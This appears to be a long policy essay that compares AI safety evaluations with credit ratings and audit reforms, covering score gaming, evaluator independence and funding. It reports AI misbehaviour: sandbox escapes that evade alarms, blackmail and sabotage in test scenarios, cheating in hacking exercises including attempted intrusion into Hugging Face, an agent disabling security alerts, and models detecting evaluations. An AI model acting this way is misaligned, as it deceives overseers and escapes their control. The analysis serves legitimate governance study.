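Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts helped introduce a separate bipartisan bill in July 2026. MLex (2026) mentioned it in connection with possible federal audit requirements and quoted Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, who expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit". Any bill that Congress does not pass by 3 January 2027, when its current term ends, will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

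## How AI test scores can rise without safer systems

If a law made the release of an AI system depend on a test result, developers would gain by influencing that result, as bond issuers did with ratings. Unlike bond issuers, though, AI developers sometimes want a low grade rather than a high one.

### High scores for safety, low scores for danger

A safety test measures how a system behaves, such as whether it refuses to help with a crime. A test of dangerous abilities measures what the system could do, such as break into computers. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, developers may postpone a release if a system behaves badly, and may restrict what it does for the public if it is very capable in hacking or biology. A developer therefore gains from a high score on a safety test and a low score on a test of dangerous abilities.

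Testing errors can favor the developer by making a safety score too high, as when testers overlook harmful answers, or a danger score too low, as when they give up on a hard task too early. The developer has little reason to look for these errors and good reason to correct those that make its system look less safe, much as Medicare insurers contest only the errors that lower their star ratings.

Danger scores also depend on seemingly technical choices, such as how many attempts the tester allows. If a system solves a hacking task on 10% of its attempts, a tester who allows one attempt will usually see it fail. With ten independent attempts, it will succeed at least once about 65% of the time. A real attacker can usually try again, so a test with one attempt understates the risk.

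How refusals are counted matters just as much. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 could get out of a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach. AISI used a pre-release version without its safeguards, but the model still refused to try in 64% of runs. When it did try in the least protected sandbox, it escaped without setting off an alarm 45% of the time, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026). AISI left the refusals out of that figure. Counting them as failures would have reduced it to about 16%, if refusals were equally common in that sandbox. A developer would benefit from the lower figure, but it would mislead anyone worried about users who get around the refusals.

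Some danger thresholds have no published number. In November 2026 Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the company's second threshold for biological risk. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the decision but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what score would have changed it. Without a number, outsiders cannot check whether results cluster just below the threshold, and the developer can wait until it has seen the score to decide what counts as too dangerous.

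### Luck at a pass mark

A system that answers 94% of questions acceptably can pass a test with a 95% cutoff by luck. On a test of 500 questions, it needs 475 acceptable answers and gets 470 on average. The standard deviation is √(500 × 0.94 × 0.06), or about 5.3 answers, so it passes about 20% of the time. If the developer can make five independent attempts and report the best, the chance of passing rises to 1 - 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

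| True rate of acceptable answers | Chance of passing in one try | Chance of passing at least once in five |
|---|---|---|
| 92% | 0.6% | 3% |
| 93% | 4% | 20% |
| 94% | 20% | 67% |
| 95% | 55% | 98% |
| 96% | 89% | over 99% |

Repeated tries also help systems that meet the standard. A system exactly at the standard fails its first test 45% of the time, so banning second tries would be harsh. A longer test better separates systems that meet the standard from those that fall short. With 2,000 questions, the 94% system passes a single test only about 3% of the time, and at least one of five tests about 14% of the time.

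The five tries may come from five variants of a system instead of one system tested five times. Variants of the same model tend to fail the same questions, so their scores on the same test are correlated. The chance that at least one of the five passes falls from 67% when scores are independent to about 49% when their correlation is 0.5, and to about 31% when it is 0.9. If the variants gave identical answers, the chance would stay at 20%. But drawing new questions for each try makes the results independent again, even for five copies of the same system. A rule that required fresh questions to prevent memorisation would therefore make repeated tries more valuable unless it also limited their number.

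Variants can also differ in quality. If each variant's luck is independent, the chance that at least one of three variants passes is about 66% when their true rates are 93%, 94% and 95%, compared with 49% when all three are at 94%. Some of this advantage is legitimate, because the developer is more likely to end up with a better variant. The main dispute over selective submission to AI leaderboards is how much of the gain comes from finding a better model and how much from luck.

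### Choosing which version to submit

Chatbot Arena is a public website where a user types a question, sees answers from two unnamed AI models and votes for the better one. Its operator, LMArena, turns millions of votes into a score for each model. A 100-point lead means that users should prefer the higher-scoring model about 64% of the time. The score reflects what users like rather than how safe a model is. It has no legal force, but a high ranking attracts publicity.

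*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records from Chatbot Arena and found that some developers had tested many versions of a model in private and published only the best score. Between January and March 2025, it counted 27 private versions from Meta, all tested shortly before the release of Llama 4, and ten from Google. Meta's total was 43 with a separate leaderboard for models that handle images included. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard. They began the study after noticing that the site showed one of those models to users less often than competing models.

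Singh and colleagues simulated the gain in score from choosing the best version. The main text of their paper reports a gain of about 50 points for 20 versions, but the summary of the same results reports about 100 points for only ten. They also ran two small experiments on the live site. In the first, two identical copies of a Cohere model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. In the second, two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

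LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes the size of the effect. LMArena calculates that a developer that tested 50 versions would gain only about 11 points from luck once each version had 3,000 votes, and that the gain would shrink towards zero as new votes arrived. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, points out that the simulated gain depends almost entirely on how much the researchers assumed the versions' scores would vary. The note also objects to treating real differences between versions as bias, because a benchmark is supposed to help developers find their best model.

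LMArena is probably right that luck alone would not produce a gain of 100 points. The best score among 50 equally good versions is on average about 2.25 standard deviations above their true level, so an 11-point gain implies a standard deviation of about 5 points. The margins of error for Cohere's identical copies imply a standard deviation of about 11 points, which suggests that the copies received fewer votes. With errors that large, identical copies would differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. Chance is less likely to explain the 38-point gap between the two different versions, although Singh and colleagues chose the extreme scores for that comparison.

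A small gain can still matter on a crowded leaderboard, where 17 points spanned four other models, and it would matter even more at a legal cutoff. LMArena keeps collecting votes after a model's release, so the effect of early luck fades. If a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, LMArena planned to mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. A regulator that tested a system once and issued a permanent pass would never correct for early luck.

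The argument about real differences depends on what the score measures. Choosing the version with the most votes would be harmless if users' votes measured quality perfectly, but a developer with 27 versions may find one that has learned to please voters without becoming more useful or accurate. Similarly, the best-scoring of many versions on a safety test may be the safest, or it may just happen to handle that test's questions well.

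The two sides also disagree about access to private testing. LMArena says it published its testing policy in March 2024 and that any developer may submit as many versions as its capacity allows. Singh and colleagues found no private versions from academic laboratories and concluded that only some developers knew of the option. They recommended publishing every score, including those of private versions. Sangiorgi and Spatt proposed the same disclosure for bond ratings.

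### Training towards the test

Each version a developer enters for private testing also collects prompts from users, which the developer can use to train its next model. Singh and colleagues increased the share of prompts they collected from 5.9% with one version to 19.4% with three.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" tested the effect of training on Chatbot Arena data by comparing versions of a model trained on the same total amount of data, with different shares from Arena. Raising the Arena share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but brought only limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena, which runs Chatbot Arena, replied that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions judged by an AI model, so the result does not show that human voters would have noticed the same improvement. ArenaHard scores are closely correlated with Arena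 scores (98.6%), but that relationship may not hold for a model trained specifically on Arena questions.

A safety test provides clearer evidence. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's work on a fault in its Claude 4 models. In fictional scenarios, the models sometimes blackmailed an engineer, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime to reach a goal. The researchers tried several kinds of extra training on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it still misbehaved in these scenarios. They measured the training data in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

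| Extra training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| Good behaviour with ethical reasoning, in similar scenarios | about 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set with ethical reasoning | about 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on scenarios similar to the test could nearly eliminate misbehaviour on it, but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits of other situations. In the advice data, the user faced the dilemma and the model only had to give advice, but training on this data worked about as well on the test and gave the best results in the audits.

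Suppose a regulator allowed misbehaviour in at most 5% of the test scenarios. The untrained model would fail, while the model trained on 85 million tokens of similar scenarios and the model trained on advice would pass with about the same score. The regulator could not tell from the test that only the model trained on advice had also improved elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues call training on the test risky because it removes the visible symptom without removing much of the underlying problem.

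A released model showed a similar pattern. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to those in the blackmail test, and the model's blackmail rate on the test was close to zero. But in situations unlike those it was trained on, it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude 4.6 models. The later models differed in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment. The audits were also Anthropic's own, and an outside evaluator might have chosen different ones.

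Anthropic's researchers got a misleading score without cheating. They found a fault, collected examples of it and trained the model to do better, which is how engineers normally fix faults. In terms of the bunching model, a developer may not know in advance whether its work will produce a real improvement or only a higher score.

### Questions and answers that leak

A model can also score too well because its training data included the answers. Many benchmarks are public, and the web pages that developers collect for training may contain the questions, the answers or discussions of both. This can happen without anyone at the company intending it.

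If a system answers every leaked question acceptably, leaking half the test halves its expected errors. This raises the expected score of a system with a true rate of 90% to 95%. A system with a true rate of 94% reaches an expected 95% if only one-sixth of the test leaks. As with the other methods, systems just below the cutoff need the least help. Leaks matter less under China's pass rates, because companies there write their own question banks and already know the questions.

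AI systems that can use the internet may also look for answers during a test. In 2026 AISI examined how often this and other rule-breaking occurred in its hacking exercises, in which a model must find a hidden piece of text inside a simulated computer system. All five models it studied broke the rules in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the results for 475 runs of each model:

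| Model | Developer | Runs with rule-breaking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

The most common ways models broke the rules included searching online for solutions and attacking systems outside the exercise. AISI found no clear link between a model's general ability and how often it broke the rules, and attributed much of the difference between models to how developers had trained them.

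These percentages count attempts, including unsuccessful ones, so they do not measure how much the scores rose, but they do set a rough upper limit. If every detected case had turned a failure into a success, GPT-5.4's score would have been 14.1 percentage points too high. The real effect was probably smaller, although AISI's automated monitor may have missed some cases. Asking the models was also unreliable, because they described their own rule-breaking as wrong less than half the time.

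The error would not have helped the developers here. Hacking is a dangerous ability, so a score that is too high could lead to stricter safeguards than the model needs. Leaked answers would also raise scores on a benchmark of useful skills, but there the higher score would make the model look better to customers.

Keeping the answers off the public internet may not prevent this. The Decoder also reports that OpenAI models tried to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get the solution to a benchmark.

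### Measuring the wrong thing

Even an honest score on secret questions may measure something other than safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) compared dozens of AI models' scores on common safety benchmarks with their general abilities. Many of the safety scores were highly correlated with general ability. A developer could therefore make a model more capable and present its higher safety score as progress on safety, a practice the paper calls safetywashing.

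If a test describes a moral dilemma and asks which action is right, a weak model may fail because it misunderstands the description, and a stronger one may pass because it reads better. If the correlation between test scores and general ability is 0.9, differences in ability account for 81% of the variation in scores (0.9²). The other 19% comes from everything else, including luck and any difference in the models' values.

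A safety test can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with general capability. A medical chatbot that makes fewer mistakes is safer for patients, whatever the reason. But a legal cutoff on such a test would favour the most capable models, which could also do the most damage if they misbehaved or were misused. Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation does not prove a test is good, since a test that measured nothing would also have one.

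Developers have since added tests that measure conduct more directly. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists tests of whether its GPT-6.2 models get around restrictions, conceal obstacles from users or exceed their permissions. General ability would less obviously raise these scores, because a more capable model may also be better at getting around restrictions.

Another weakness of conduct tests is that recent models often recognise them. 凤凰网 reported in December 2026 that in 96% of runs of one pre-release AISI test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

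In a study of six models published in November, OpenAI found that the models looked less safe in a test than in real work. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared a test of whether models respect warnings with similar situations in real programming work. All six models did worse on the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Misunderstanding the test's purpose seems to explain part of the gap. Models that guessed the purpose correctly succeeded in 61.3% of attempts, compared with 22.8% for those that guessed the opposite purpose. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones.

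Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real work, so the test was useful for ranking them. But to set a cutoff, a regulator also needs to know how often a model with a given score will behave well in real work. If the gaps in the study applied to other models, one that respected warnings in 60% of test cases might do so in 70% of real cases or in 97%. Bank regulators had the same problem when they based cutoffs on letter grades.

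### How grading an AI system differs from grading a bond

Defaults reveal bad bond ratings, though this can take years. B-rated borrowers have defaulted about 16 times as often as BBB-rated ones, so if an agency routinely gave BBB ratings to borrowers that deserved a B, anyone who counted defaults would notice.

AI disasters are too rare to show whether an evaluator's grades are too lenient. Suppose an evaluator puts the chance that a system causes a disaster at 0.1% a year, and the true chance is 1%. There is a 90% chance that ten years will pass without a disaster, compared with 99% if the evaluator is right. Ten years without a disaster would therefore be little evidence that the evaluator's estimate was correct. A rating agency can check its grades against the outcomes of thousands of bonds, but there are too few leading AI models to do the same. OpenAI acknowledges that some serious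 failures may be too rare to appear in ordinary use. Evaluators are also more tempted to be lenient when they are unlikely to be found out, as in the reputation model of Mathis and colleagues.

Harm from AI can also be hard to recognise. The victim of a fraud may never learn that the criminal used an AI system, let alone which one or whether a better safety test would have caught the weakness. Investors who lose money on a bond, by contrast, know that a payment was missed and which borrower missed it.

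Common failures are in some ways easier to check than bond ratings. A popular AI system handles so many requests that a fault affecting one in 10,000 will appear almost at once, whereas a bond may take years to default. OpenAI monitors its own use of its models for such faults, and has disclosed a case in which an agent switched off security alerts because it misinterpreted an instruction not to send messages. But the developer usually holds the records of these faults, so an outside evaluator can use them only with the developer's cooperation.

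Bond investors could also check a rating against the bond's yield. An AI system's price might not reflect a careless safety grade, because customers mostly pay for usefulness and much of the harm from an unsafe system may fall on other people.

Testers can, however, put copies of the same AI system through a thousand versions of the same situation, whereas nobody can put the same borrower through a thousand recessions. This makes it easier to measure and reduce the effect of chance on the results, provided the system behaves in the tests as it would in use.

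The system may also change after the test. A bond's terms usually stay the same after it is issued, and rating agencies revise their grades as the issuer's finances change. But an AI developer can retrain a model, give it new tools or alter its safeguards within days. Anthropic sells the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, with looser safeguards on Mythos, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. A safety grade for Fable would therefore not apply to Mythos, though a test of the underlying model's abilities might apply to both.

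Even a test run shortly before release may cover a different version of the model. Mowshowitz notes that the nonprofit evaluator METR tested an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released, so the test probably overstated the released model's dangerous abilities. If a developer improved its model after the test, the test would understate them, but the published score would look the same.

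## Who chooses and pays the grader

AI developers usually decide which outside evaluators may test their models before release, just as bond issuers choose the agencies that rate them. Many proposed remedies would have someone other than the party being graded choose or pay the grader. The best evidence on whether this works comes from an experiment with factories in western India.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

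Since 1996, heavily polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly audit by a certified outside firm. Under the original system, each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited three times a year, measured pollution in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the state's Pollution Control Board. The rules looked strict, since an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

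But the prices were suspiciously low. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) estimated that a full audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of factory in their study, cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out. Factories reported paying 24,000 on average, and both auditors and factories said a report could be bought for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 ($200 to $300). At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

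Working with the Board, the researchers put about half of 473 factories, chosen at random, under a new system for 2009 and 2010. It differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days later.
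- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, engineers also repeated readings at factories under the old system, whose auditors had not expected it. These are the approximate results for all pollutants together:

| Share of readings | Old system: auditors | Old system: engineers | New system: auditors | New system: engineers |
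|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within the legal limit | 85% | 56% | 67% | 62% |
| Just within it (75% to 100% of the limit) | 37% | 10% | 18% | 9% |

Under the old system, the auditors' readings bunched just below the limit, but the engineers' did not. If factories had been cleaning up just enough to comply, both sets of readings would have clustered there. The gap was even wider for soot and dust from boilers, where auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit and engineers found that 59% did. The engineers also found more very clean factories than the auditors had reported, perhaps because it was cheaper for auditors to write down a narrow pass than to measure anything.

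The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at the factories with the new system, so the reduction can't be due to better auditors.

Pollution fell too, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the reduction at 28%. The reduction came mainly from water pollution and from the dirtiest factories, while the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The Board's penalties probably explain this pattern. Closure warnings and power cuts made up fewer than 10% of its responses to readings below 1.5 times the limit, compared with more than 70% for readings over ten times the limit. A factory slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest audit. The average reduction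 is uncertain because it depends partly on a few factories under the old system with extremely high readings. Capping those readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

### Which changes mattered

The new system combined random assignment, central payment, repeat readings and bonuses at every factory, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. An assigned auditor with a guaranteed fee could still skip the measurements. If factories chose their own auditors, repeat readings would give auditors only a weak incentive to be accurate, because a reputation for leniency would still bring in clients.

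Reported pollution at factories under the new system fell during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began. This timing is some evidence that the bonuses had an effect, but the comparison was not randomised, so something else that changed that year could have contributed.

Repeat readings can deter cheating even when they cover a small share of the work. If an auditor invents ten readings and engineers have a 20% chance of repeating each one, there is an 89% chance that they will check at least one invented reading (1 - 0.8¹⁰).

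Gujarat later extended the reforms to the whole state. According to 3ie, which supported the research, the revised audit scheme of January 2015 cited the experiment. J-PAL reports that software now assigns the auditors at random and factories pay a fixed amount. Factories can therefore no longer use payment to reward a lenient auditor.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated costs of $1,300 per factory and benefits of $7,300. They warned that the results might weaken over time, for instance if the engineers began to collude with the auditors.

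### When S&P began charging issuers

S&P's switch from charging investors to charging issuers comes closer to showing the effect of payment alone. *Sowing the Seeds of a Future Crisis* places the agencies' move to issuer-pays between 1968 and 1970, but Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, date S&P's switch to 1974, four years after Moody's. During those four years, the same company bond could have a Moody's rating paid for by its issuer and an S&P rating paid for by investors.

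Jiang and colleagues compared S&P's and Moody's ratings of bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Before S&P's switch in July 1974, its ratings were lower than Moody's for the same bonds. Afterwards S&P's ratings rose to the same level as Moody's. A general improvement in companies' finances would not explain this, because it should have raised Moody's ratings too.

S&P's ratings rose by an average of about a fifth of a category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. The increase lowered the yield by about 0.1 percentage points, which saved the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds whose issuers had more to gain from a better grade or probably paid higher fees, as one would expect if the fees were influencing the analysts.

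A rise in ratings is not necessarily inflation, though, since S&P might previously have been too strict. Bonsall argues this in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014), which found that agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely at predicting defaults, relative to agencies paid by investors. The fees may have both paid for better analysis and made S&P more lenient toward its most valuable customers. The increase was small compared with the inflation of CDO ratings thirty years later.

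### Why investors may want a lenient grade

Having investors pay removes the conflict of interest only if they want an accurate grade. An investor deciding whether to buy a bond wants one, because an inflated grade could lead it into a loss. If it already owns the bond and a higher grade would reduce its required capital, it wants the higher grade. An investor that has bet against the bond wants a low grade.

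An experiment in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) found that the paying client's position biased participants' ratings. The bias was weaker when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, whose scrutiny could presumably expose a bad rating. The private letter ratings that US life insurers use are subject to the conflict of interest but receive very little of this scrutiny.

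*Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies*, a theoretical paper, argues that regulators' reliance on ratings has probably distorted them more than who pays for them. *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings* (Lucas, 2023) argues that critics are wrong to assume ratings would become accurate if issuers stopped choosing and paying agencies. Removing a grader's incentive to be lenient may also leave it with no incentive to be accurate. The Gujarat experiment dealt with this problem by rewarding accuracy as well as removing the reward for leniency.

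### The plan to assign rating agencies

After the financial crisis, the US Congress came close to adopting a similar approach for securitised debt. In May 2010 the Senate passed a proposal by Al Franken, a Democrat, and Roger Wicker, a Republican, as part of the bill that became the Dodd-Frank Act. An independent board would have chosen the agency that gave each new product its first rating. According to Franken (2013), in *Credit Rating Agencies*, most of the board would have been investors, such as managers of pension funds and university endowments, alongside academics and representatives of banks and rating agencies. The board would have assigned work according to an agency's capacity and expertise and, over time, its record of accuracy.

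Under this plan, issuers might still have bought more ratings after the first one, but they could not have hidden a bad first rating by going elsewhere.

Inside Mortgage Finance's *Reg Reform Conferees Favor Credit Rating Agencies By Striking Franken Amendment* reported that House and Senate negotiators had replaced the requirement with a study. The final law still required the SEC to set up an assignment system after the study, and to use the Senate's version unless it found a better one, according to the SEC's *Solicitation of Comment to Assist in Study on Assigned Credit Ratings* (2011). But the SEC had to do so only "as the Commission determines is necessary or appropriate", so it could decide against creating a system.

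The Financial Services Roundtable, an industry group, called the Senate's system costly, imperfect and untested. S&P argued that government assignment could slow markets and disrupt the flow of capital. SEC staff published their study in December 2012, setting out the advantages and drawbacks of several options without choosing one. The last step recorded in Chapman and Cutler's *Franken Amendment (Section 939F)* is a public discussion the SEC held in May 2013, and issuers still choose and pay their agencies.

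The SEC already had a milder alternative, which required issuers to share their data with other agencies so that those agencies could publish unsolicited ratings. Franken said it had produced only one or two ratings by the time of the study. Troy Paredes, an SEC commissioner, pointed out that publishing a negative rating of a potential client might not help an agency win business.

Jules Kroll, head of the agency now called KBRA, supported reform at the 2013 discussion and accused the three largest agencies of "selling themselves out". KBRA has since become one of the main suppliers of the private ratings that regulators and researchers suspect of being too lenient. This does not prove that KBRA's own ratings are inflated, but a new agency paid in the same way as the largest three has the same incentive to inflate ratings.

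### What AI evaluators depend on

AI evaluators usually work under contracts with the developers whose systems they test. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California Assembly member behind the state's two auditing laws, said evaluators had told her they needed to be careful because they wanted companies to let them back in (Jefferson Public Radio, *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all*, October 2026).

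In the same report, Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compared AI audits with bond ratings before 2008, when sellers could shop for the grade they wanted. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators had raised related concerns in a letter in September. They urged developers to use evaluators who keep full editorial control over their findings and disclose conflicts of interest, and to give several evaluation groups the same access as their own safety staff.

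The comparison with bond ratings fits some evaluators better than others. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, according to Chan and Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*. But developers give it access to their systems and free use of their models, which METR also uses for its own research and engineering. A developer could therefore pressure METR without paying it.

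Access matters more to an AI evaluator than to a rating agency. An agency that loses a company as a client can usually still rate it from its published accounts, much as John Moody rated railways. An evaluator without a developer's cooperation can test only what the developer has released to the public and cannot see its internal records. AB 1405's independence rules cover financial, business and employment ties but do not remove the evaluator's dependence on the developer for access.

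Developers also have legitimate reasons to be selective about evaluators, since a careless one could leak an unreleased model or let it attack real websites during a test. Anthropic set new security requirements for outside evaluators after incidents with Claude, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*. Such requirements may be sensible and still give a developer more control over who tests its models.

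### Embedded evaluators and redactions

In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to its employees'. It compared them to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

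OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as evaluators. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

A bank cannot dismiss its examiners, who work for a government agency, but Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators and agreed the terms with them.

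For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR studied the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

METR spent about 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. Its November report concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, but Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing more detailed estimates. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR as saying that the redacted material included some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions about risk.

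Redaction is less harmful than what bond issuers could do before 2010, when they could hide an entire rating without investors knowing it existed. Readers of METR's report at least know that something important is missing. But they can't check the reasoning behind METR's conclusions, and Anthropic has an interest in what they can see.

### METR's criticism of Anthropic

Dependence on access may have given METR a good reason to be lenient with Anthropic in October 2026. Anthropic's August risk report, which is 186 pages long according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), covered three kinds of catastrophic risk, including misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developer did not intend. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. METR published its review of the misalignment section on 20 October, five days after Anthropic announced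 the embedded arrangement.

METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

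The criticism is strong even though METR needs Anthropic's cooperation, and access to unpublished examples made it stronger. METR did not visibly suffer for the criticism, since OpenAI named it as an embedded evaluator the following month. The case is evidence against the prediction that any evaluator who depends on a developer will flatter it.

METR's review is weaker evidence about evaluators in general. METR doesn't need fees from developers and has a reputation to protect, and its overall verdict still agreed with Anthropic's. An evaluator that depends on contracts might have written a milder review or declined the work. Outsiders also cannot count the criticisms evaluators decided not to make.

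Anthropic also did not need METR's approval to release a model. If the law had required it, a bad review could have cost the company far more, and Anthropic would have had a much stronger reason to look for another evaluator. CDO arrangers were in a similar position because they could not sell the AAA tranches without the rating. METR's review therefore shows that an evaluator with access can criticize a developer when little money depends on its verdict.

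Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that companies assessed only because the law requires it tend to do the minimum, which makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes.

### Paying evaluators from a common fund

Siegel-Singh wants companies and governments to pool money for evaluators so that no developer pays its own, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) sets out a version in which leading AI companies would each contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. A company spending $19 billion would contribute about $10 million, and one spending $100 billion would contribute $50 million. Koivula and Tlaie consider these amounts similar to what large listed companies pay their financial auditors.

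An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the evaluators and pay them. After a set period, it would rotate evaluators who worked with a single company. Evaluators would also have a protected way to report interference.

The plan resembles the Gujarat experiment's central pool, with one advantage: contributions would grow automatically with AI spending. But it would be weaker if it were voluntary, because an AI company could stop contributing or refuse to let an evaluator in, whereas the factories in the experiment could not reject their auditor. METR already takes no fees from developers but depends on them for access, so the fund would do little to reduce that dependence unless it also secured access.

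The fund's managers would also need a reason to prefer strict evaluators. If the companies controlled the fund's board, they could collectively choose lenient ones. Even independent managers might judge evaluators by whether the companies found them easy to work with. Repeating a random sample of the tests, as the engineers did in Gujarat, would give the managers a better measure. Siegel-Singh suggests a cheaper check, in which evaluators share their results so that others can judge the quality of their work.

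### Competing private regulators

Other proposals would let companies keep choosing their graders but put the graders under closer supervision. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) proposes that governments require AI companies to buy regulation from private organisations, which would compete for their business. At the time, Jack Clark worked at OpenAI and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, was affiliated with it.

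Under Clark and Hadfield's proposal, a government decides what regulation must achieve. For commercial drones, their main example, this could be a maximum accident rate. Private regulators then develop their own rules and tests for reaching that goal, and each drone company must sign up with one of these regulators.

Clark and Hadfield argue that AI changes too fast for public agencies, which also lack money and technical staff. A private regulator could attract investment, hire specialists and work in several countries. It would gain customers by finding cheaper ways to meet the goal the government sets. Companies regulating themselves might be just as quick, but they, rather than the government, would decide how much safety was enough.

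Private regulators might compete by being lenient, as rating agencies did. Clark and Hadfield acknowledge this danger and cite the Boeing 737 MAX crashes and the agencies' role in the 2008 crisis as warnings. They find more hopeful examples in the private certification of medical devices and in British legal services, where approved bodies regulate lawyers. They argue that governments must regulate the private regulators directly and design the market to prevent collusion and capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees.

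As with rating agencies, the threat of losing business deters private regulators from being lenient only if they are likely enough to be caught. Drone accidents are common enough for officials to notice a lenient regulator, but AI catastrophes are too rare for that, so officials would have to repeat some of the private regulators' tests or hire someone independent to do it. Repeating tests requires some of the technical staff whose scarcity is the main argument for private regulators, although checking a sample takes fewer people than doing all the tests.

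## Changing the rule instead of the grader

Random assignment, common funds and supervised private regulators are all meant to make graders stricter. A regulator can also assume that some grades will be lenient and change the legal effect of grades so that applicants gain less from a lenient one.

### Taking ratings out of the rules

The simplest change is to stop using the grade. Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act gave every US federal agency a year to review its rules for references to credit ratings. According to the OCC, each agency then had to replace those references with whatever standard of creditworthiness it thought appropriate.

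Three months after the Act, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body of financial regulators, adopted a similar policy. Its *Principles for Reducing Reliance on CRA Ratings* (2010) attributes herding and cliff effects to rating thresholds in laws and contracts. The FSB (2010) said in its announcement that an official "seal of approval" had weakened investors' ability to judge credit risk.

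De Pascalis (2016), in *Investors' and Market Participants' Over-Reliance on External Credit Ratings*, distinguishes two kinds of investor who rely too much on ratings. The first could analyse a bond but doesn't, because the rating already satisfies the regulator. The second lacks the information to analyse a complicated securitisation. Taking ratings out of the law gives the first investor a reason to do the analysis but doesn't help the second.

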